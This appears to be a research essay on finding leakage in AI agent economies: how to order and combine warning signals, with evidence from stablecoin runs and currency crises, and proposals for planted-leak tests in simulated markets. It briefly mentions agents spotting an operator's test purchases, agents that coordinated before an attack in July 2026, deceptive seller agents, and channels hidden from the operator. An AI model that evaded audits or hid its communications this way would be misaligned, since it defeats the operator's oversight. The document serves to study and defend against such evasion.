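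The operator also needs to confirm leaks independently of the signal, through random audits or test purchases. Suppose audits confirm 20 leaks in each half of the year, and the message filter had flagged 12 of the first 20 but only four of the second 20. A difference that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so the operator would have good reason to think the filter was failing, even if the number of flagged messages looked reassuringly low.

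Agents might recognize the test purchases too. OpenAI faced a similar problem with safety tests, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* addresses it by starting from real user conversations with identifying details removed. An operator could likewise base its test purchases on real past offers.

Manheim (2020) argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that some forms of distortion are unavoidable because of the nature of metrics. An operator should therefore expect to retire signals. The more leaks it can confirm independently, the sooner it can notice that a signal has failed. With 20 confirmed leaks per half-year it could notice within months, but with five in 200 weeks, as in the earlier example, it might never be sure.

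## Which signals lead, which lag, and which false alarms they share

The arguments for the five signals conflict over which one moves first. If owners try the gate first, conversion requests should rise before messages about outside payments do. If every private sale starts with a conversation, the messages should rise first. The order matters because an operator with a small staff will want to check the earliest signal most often and use the later ones to confirm it.

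The order in which the signals appear probably depends on how much the gate lets through. Nobody has tested this on an agent economy, but statisticians have several ways to do so, and some digital currencies provide partial evidence.

### How to find out which signal moved first

An event study lines up confirmed leaks so that each begins in week 0, then averages a signal across all of them for each week before the leak. Kaminsky (2000), in *Currency and Banking Crises*, did this by month for 76 currency crises, counting for each month how many indicators had given a warning in that month or the previous eight. The average count was about 70% higher in the two years before a crisis than in calm times, but it rose only slightly as the crisis approached, so it revealed little about when the crisis would begin.

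Event studies depend on accurate starting dates. Suppose an operator dates a leak from the first private payment it found, unaware of another three weeks earlier. A compute residual that rose two weeks before the known payment would look like a leading signal, although it lagged the leak by a week.

Lagged correlation uses every week instead of only the confirmed leaks, so it requires an estimate of leakage for each week. The operator correlates the signal with leakage in the same week, one week later, two weeks later and so on. If the correlation is highest at two weeks, the signal tends to lead by two weeks. Growth in the economy can push up both series and make them correlate at every lag, so comparing weekly changes is safer than comparing levels.

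A Granger test asks whether a signal's past improves a forecast of leakage that already uses leakage's own past:

Leakage this week = a + b × leakage last week + c × signal last week + error

If c is reliably different from zero, statisticians say the signal "Granger-causes" leakage. The name is misleading because a third factor can cause both. A fall in the outside price of compute might prompt some owners to request dollars the next day and others to sell credits privately a week later. Conversion requests would then help predict private sales, even if no owner did both. The signal would still be a useful warning, but closing the gate wouldn't stop the sales.

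Infrequent data can hide a real lead or create a false one. *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016), a study of methods for analyzing brain activity, shows that the Granger causality test quickly loses power when the gap between readings exceeds the natural time scale of the process. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) examined false leads by simulating one series that drove another, then skipping or averaging data points. The standard test was more prone to this error than two variants that compare the strength of the effect in both directions. One of these variants also compares the data with a time-reversed copy.

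Finance researchers have their own measures for an asset that trades in two markets. The "information share" is the proportion of the variation in the asset's underlying value that one market's price movements explain. The "component share" is that market's weight in the combination of prices that represents the underlying value. Putniņš, in *What do price discovery metrics really measure?*, used simulations to show that both can identify the slower market as the leader if its price is less noisy. A combination of the two, which Yan and Zivot derived in 2010, corrects for this:

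Leadership of market 1 = (information share 1 ÷ information share 2) × (component share 2 ÷ component share 1)

A result above 1 means market 1 moved first. Suppose market 1 is the outside market for compute, with an information share of 60% and a component share of 80%. The combination is (60 ÷ 40) × (20 ÷ 80) = 0.375, so the inside market moved first, even though each share on its own suggests that the outside market leads. Putniņš applied an adapted version to a study of European carbon permits and reversed the study's conclusion that futures prices led the spot market.

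The correction could matter a lot for an agent economy. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that agents in a standard auction experiment converged on the competitive price less well than people did. If prices inside are noisier than prices outside, the uncorrected measures will tend to identify the outside market as the leader.

These measures need two prices that both move, so they can't compare a price with a count of messages. The official credit rate is fixed, so the operator could use the measures only for something like compute, or for credits quoted on two outside venues. The two prices also have to converge in the long run, which a narrow gate may prevent. Fruet Dias, Fernandes and Scherrer found that information shares are not comparable across sampling intervals, so the operator shouldn't compare a figure from hourly prices with one from daily prices. Researchers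 don't yet agree on what it means for one price to lead another, and *Misguided Price Discovery* proposes another measure based on how accurately each price tracks the underlying value.

### Why the order should depend on the gate

An open gate converts every request at the official rate, a rationed gate converts requests up to a limit, and a sealed gate converts nothing. With an open gate, conversion demand should move first, since few owners would accept a discount from a stranger when they can get the full price. With a rationed gate, unfilled requests should grow first, and the price gap should widen once some owners tire of waiting. With a sealed gate, messages should be the first signal, since there are no requests and credits have no outside price until somebody trades.

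The best evidence comes from stablecoins, the dollar-linked tokens that x402 uses for payments. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, redeems it for $1 from approved customers, while everyone else trades it on exchanges, so USDC has both a gate and an outside price. *In the Shadow of Bank Runs* (Du, Sonawane and Watsky, 2025) tracks both by the hour in March 2023, when a bank holding part of USDC's reserves failed.

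Regulators took over the bank at 11:37 a.m. on Friday, March 10. Redemptions rose sharply and peaked shortly before Circle announced, at about 10 p.m., that around 8% of its reserves were stuck at the bank. Circle then stopped nearly all redemptions for the weekend, and the price fell as low as 86 cents. It recovered fully on Monday, once redemptions resumed.

Redemptions moved before the price while the gate was open, and the price reached its low after the gate closed. But the gate closed at almost the same time as Circle's announcement, and either could have caused the fall. The price also recovered sharply on Sunday evening, after the government promised to protect the bank's depositors but before the gate reopened.

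A smaller gate, for another stablecoin called Dai, provides clearer evidence. An automatic facility exchanged USDC for Dai one-for-one, up to 950 million a day. While it ran, the prices of the two coins fell together. When it reached its cap, USDC fell further than Dai, and when it resumed, the prices converged again. News about the bank can't easily explain why the price gap opened and closed at those times.

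Limited access to redemption also seems to produce larger price gaps in normal times. Ma, Zeng and Zhang (2025) found in *Stablecoin Runs and the Centralization of Arbitrage* that six customers redeemed Tether's coin, USDT, in an average month, compared with 521 for USDC. USDT's average discount was 0.54%, compared with 0.01% for USDC. Differences in the coins' reserves could explain part of the difference in discounts.

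Ma and colleagues warn that these discounts are not in themselves signs of a run. In their model, a wider gate makes a run more likely, because early sellers push the price down less, so others have more reason to join them. A price gap near zero might therefore mean only that the gate is wide, so the operator would have to watch requests instead.

*Official and Parallel Exchange Rates* (Gray, 2021) describes the order expected for a rationed gate in the case of national currencies. A central bank keeps its official rate too high and can't supply enough foreign currency to meet legitimate demand, and then a parallel market develops. Gray doesn't measure how long the outside price takes to appear after demand goes unmet.

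When a gate opens, pressure to leave can also shift from a price gap to withdrawals. Investors in the Grayscale Bitcoin Trust, a fund that holds bitcoin, could trade its shares but not redeem them. An analyst quoted by CoinDesk (2024) blamed this for the "massive discount" on the shares. In January 2024 the fund became an exchange-traded fund, which allowed redemptions. Investors took out $2.2 billion in about a week, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2024), and Bloomberg reported the following month that the discount had disappeared. But a price gap can respond to news about a gate before the gate changes. CoinDesk says the discount had already narrowed to 5.6% before regulators approved the change, probably because traders expected approval.

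The compute residual and movement to open venues should mostly confirm leaks that other signals suggested earlier. The full conjecture follows, with the main evidence for and against each part.

| Situation | Expected order | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open gate | Conversion demand first | USDC redemptions surged before the price reached its low | Owners avoiding a fee or an identity check may never use the gate |
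| Rationed gate | Unfilled requests, then the price gap | USDC fell below Dai when the exchange facility reached its cap | Owners who expect a shortage can sell before a queue forms |
| Sealed gate | Messages first | In July 2026, agents with no approved channel talked for days before attacking | Some game currencies have long-standing outside prices that a seller can simply look up |
| Compute residual, any gate | With the leak or after it | A small leak can take weeks to stand out from forecasting errors | An agent may do free trial work before its first paid job |
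| Movement to open venues, any gate | After the first leaks | An owner needs regular customers before moving an agent permanently | Trading on open exchanges rose early in March 2023 |

In the first row, a rise in requests at an open gate may come first and still be a poor warning, because an owner who can convert everything at the official rate has little reason to leak. The third row probably applies only to the first few private sales. After that, credits have an outside price, and the operator can watch it too.

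The evidence in the last row comes from *Primary and Secondary Markets for Stablecoins* (Watsky, Allen and colleagues, 2024). Decentralized exchanges, which anyone can use without registering, handled over $20 billion on March 11, 2023, compared with a normal $1–3 billion a day. Their trading rose and fell before trading on conventional exchanges did. This suggests activity on an open venue can be an early signal, at least when people already know how to use it. It doesn't show that lasting departures come early, since a trader can use an open exchange for one afternoon and never return.

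### How often the operator has to look

Currency researchers typically allow 24 months between a warning and a crisis, which gives them 24 readings from monthly data. In the July 2026 incident, about two and a half days passed between the agents' first message on their main board and the attack. An operator would need a reading every two and a half hours to get 24 in that time.

A signal can't provide reliable warning if the operator reads it at intervals longer than its lead time. If the operator reads it every T days and it appears L days before a leak, the chance of at least one reading between its appearance and the leak is L ÷ T, up to 100%. If the operator needs R days to respond, only the first L − R days are useful. These are the chances for a lead time of two and a half days.

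| Time between readings | Chance of any reading before the leak | Chance of a reading at least two days before |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 8% | 2% |
| 7 days | 36% | 7% |
| 1 day | 100% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 100% | 100% |

Weekly readings miss the warning for 64% of leaks. They also make the signal look coincident in a later analysis, because the warning and the leak fall in the same week's data. An operator that keeps only weekly figures could therefore reject a good leading signal.

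More frequent readings produce more false alarms. A signal that gives a false alarm in 10% of calm hours will do so about 17 times in a calm week. To average one false alarm every ten weeks, the operator would need an hourly rate of about 0.06%. That requires a much stricter threshold, which would probably miss more leaks.

Quick detection also helps little if the operator's rules delay a response. On the Saturday of the USDC crisis, the people who governed Dai proposed cutting the exchange facility's cap to 250 million and adding a 1% fee. They approved the changes in just over two hours, but their rules required a further 48-hour wait. According to Du and colleagues, most of the turmoil was over by the time the changes took effect on Monday.

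### Causes that set off several signals at once

A jump in the outside price of compute can trigger three signals even when nothing has leaked. Suppose the outside price of a GPU-hour rises from $2.00 to $3.00 while the inside price stays at 200 credits. The price gap opens immediately. Owners who also rent outside machines ask to convert more credits because their bills have risen by half. Agents that used to do part of each job on outside machines now do all of it on the platform, so recorded tasks use more metered compute than expected.

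A leak may still follow, but the three alarms share one cause, so the operator shouldn't treat them as three independent pieces of evidence.

The same thing happened to several stablecoins in March 2023. USDP and GUSD had no direct exposure to the failed bank, but Dai could be exchanged for them too. As Dai lost value, traders bought it cheaply, exchanged it for the other two coins, and sold those. USDP fell to about 91 cents and GUSD to about 96. Dai's price followed almost the same path as USDC's, but Watsky and colleagues report that the value of USDC in circulation shrank by $9.7 billion that month, while Dai's grew slightly. So the drop in Dai's price was a false sign that holders were redeeming it for good.

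A new model could disrupt an agent economy in a similar way. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, simulated ten users who chose among six AI models and gradually came to prefer those that answered correctly. Halfway through, the researchers added a seventh model. In one scenario the newcomer, Qwen3, took 36% of questions in the second half, while Llama 3.3's share fell from 14.4% to 5.6% and Grok 4.1's from 13.8% to 4.4%. In the other scenario, where one model already had over half the market, the newcomer took only 12%.

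The simulation had only ten users, so the exact percentages mean little. But agents built on less popular models could become inactive after a new model is released, and an operator might mistake this for agents leaving for an open venue. The compute residual could also give a false alarm in the same week, as owners switch models.

Rule changes can also unexpectedly raise the lapse rate without any leakage. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market in which 25 agents hired each other for tasks such as coding and data analysis. When the researchers let agents see which model family their trading partners belonged to, trade between different families collapsed. An operator who made the same change would see many pairs of agents stop trading at once.

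Fees can keep a price gap open long after a reform. The IMF's *Potential Drivers of Post-Reform Parallel Market Premium* (2025) lists a 2.5% commission on foreign exchange among the restrictions that were probably sustaining the gap between Ethiopia's official and parallel exchange rates. If an operator introduced a similar fee, the price gap could widen and agents could mention outside payment more often, perhaps only to complain about the fee. But some owners would probably leak too, so the operator can't ignore alarms after a fee change.

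### What a second alarm adds

The value of a second alarm depends on how often the two signals give false alarms together. In the earlier example, 1% of weeks precede a leak, and a signal goes off in 60% of those weeks and 10% of calm ones. Over 10,000 weeks, that means 100 pre-leak weeks and 9,900 calm ones. The table adds a second signal with the same rates and assumes that the two signals' hits are independent.

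| When the operator acts | Pre-leak weeks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal goes off | 60 | 990 | 5.7% |
| Both go off, with independent false alarms | 36 | 99 | 26.7% |
| Both go off, with false alarms that always coincide | 36 | 990 | 3.5% |
| Either goes off, with independent false alarms | 84 | 1,881 | 4.3% |
| Either goes off, with false alarms that always coincide | 84 | 990 | 7.8% |

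If the two signals' false alarms are independent, waiting for a second signal makes alarms almost five times as likely to be right. If the false alarms always coincide, waiting misses 24 more pre-leak weeks than using one signal and prevents no false alarms, so the operator should act when either signal goes off.

Most real pairs will fall between these extremes. In this example, when the first signal correctly precedes a leak, the second also goes off 60% of the time. A second alarm therefore strengthens the first only if the second signal accompanies less than 60% of the first's false alarms. The operator can estimate that percentage without waiting for more leaks, using weeks that audits confirm were calm.

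Correct alarms may not be independent either. The compute residual can reveal work sold to outside customers, while conversion requests are more likely to rise before a sale of credits. Signals that detect different kinds of leaks seldom go off together, so an operator who always waits for both signals could miss most leaks.

Kaminsky tested four ways of combining currency indicators. The simplest counted how many were giving a warning, and another counted extreme warnings twice. A third counted any indicator that had given a warning in the current month or the previous eight. The fourth gave more weight to reliable indicators:

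Composite = sum of (1 ÷ noise-to-signal ratio) for every indicator giving a warning

An indicator with a ratio of 0.2 adds 5 to this composite, while one with a ratio of 0.5 adds 2. Kaminsky scored the forecasts from 0 for perfect to 2 for the worst possible. In pre-crisis months, the weighted composite scored 0.862, compared with 0.965 for the simple count and 0.979 for the real exchange rate alone. Giving extreme warnings double weight didn't help; that version scored 0.980.

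The weighted composite also separated dangerous months from safer ones. In 10% of the months when the composite was below 1, a currency crisis followed within 24 months. The share was 65% when the composite was between 9 and 12, and 96% when it was above 15. The average for all months was 29%. But the composite gave little warning of Indonesia's crisis in 1997. Kaminsky thought the cause was probably the finances of Indonesian companies, which none of the indicators measured.

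The weights also don't account for shared false alarms. Each signal in the 1% example has a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.17 and adds 6 to the composite, so two alarms add 12 whether they are right 27% or 3.5% of the time. Kaminsky's probabilities partly correct for this because they are based on how often crises followed each composite value. An operator would need many confirmed leaks to estimate similar probabilities.

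The third composite may be useful for a different reason. If messages move on Monday and the price gap widens on Wednesday, an operator who requires both alarms on the same day will miss the connection. Keeping each alarm active for a few days would solve this. Kaminsky kept warnings active for nine months, a little over a third of the 24-month window. The same fraction of two and a half days is about 22 hours, so an operator expecting leaks that fast would need to keep each alarm active for a much shorter time.

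### Planting leaks in a simulated market

Researchers could test the expected order of signals by planting leaks in a simulated agent economy. They should not script exactly how each leak happens, because the script would then determine the order. If it tells an agent to send a message and then sell its credits, messages will come first.

It would be better to introduce an outside buyer with dollars into the simulation on a random date and let the agents decide whether and how to trade with it. The researchers would record the first outside payment as the start of the leak but hide it from the simulated operator. They would then compute all five signals using only what the operator could see, and score them for hits, false alarms and lead time.

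*BazaarBench* saves the state of a market of 100 agents, then restarts it with a different model running 20 of them. Researchers could use the same method in a leak test, restarting the saved market several times with the outside buyer and several times without it. They could also change the 20 agents' model without adding a buyer, to see which signals a model release sets off. Other runs could include a jump in outside compute prices or a new fee. Without these harmless disturbances, the test would probably produce too few false alarms.

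The researchers would need to repeat the test with open, rationed and sealed gates. About 90 leaks per gate would be enough to estimate a 60% hit rate to within 10 percentage points, and about 860 independent calm periods would be enough for a 10% false-alarm rate to within 2 points. If messages came first with all three gates, the conjecture would be wrong. The share of correct alarms in the simulation would not apply directly to a real economy, because the researchers would have planted leaks far more often than they normally occur.

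*Diagon* measures much of what this test needs, including trades, payments, agents' wealth and the quality of their work. It also measures the tokens each task uses and compares them with a reference cost, so researchers could calculate a compute residual. But all value passes through trade between the agents. Liu and colleagues describe no outside venue or conversion gate, so researchers would have to add both.

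They would also need to change *Diagon*, which saves time by reusing a stored result when the same combination of task, model and skill appears again. This reuse would remove much of the normal variation in compute that makes small leaks hard to detect, so the residual would look more reliable than it is.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) shows how researchers can score detection when they know who is cheating. In one scenario, a deceptive agent controls up to nine of the 12 sellers in a used-car market, and buyers have to avoid its fraudulent listings. The paper combines detection with market stability, survival and profit in one Economic Alignment Score. A leak test should report detection separately, since a market where no fraud was detected could still score 0.75 out of 1.

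In the other scenario in *Agent Bazaar*, five firms compete on price. A price war there could cause a false alarm, because it would open a gap between inside and outside prices without any leakage. In one setting, 87% of firms went bankrupt when Gemini 3 Flash ran them, while none did with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so researchers should test the signals with several models. They would also have to add an outside currency and an exit route to this simulation too, since it has neither.

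*CoffeeBench* (2026) could serve as a closed economy for testing these signals. Each of its agents runs a firm in a simulated coffee supply chain, has no network access, and can trade or send messages only through one command. Researchers could add a single outside route and record every use of it. *Market-Bench* (2026) is less suitable at present because it has one market and only six time steps, though it lists trading between several markets as a possible extension. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source platform, leaves the study of how markets change over time to future work.

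A realistic test would also need owners who can make deals outside the simulated market's messages. Researchers could give half of the simulated owners a private channel that the operator can't read, then measure how many more leaks the message signal misses in that group.
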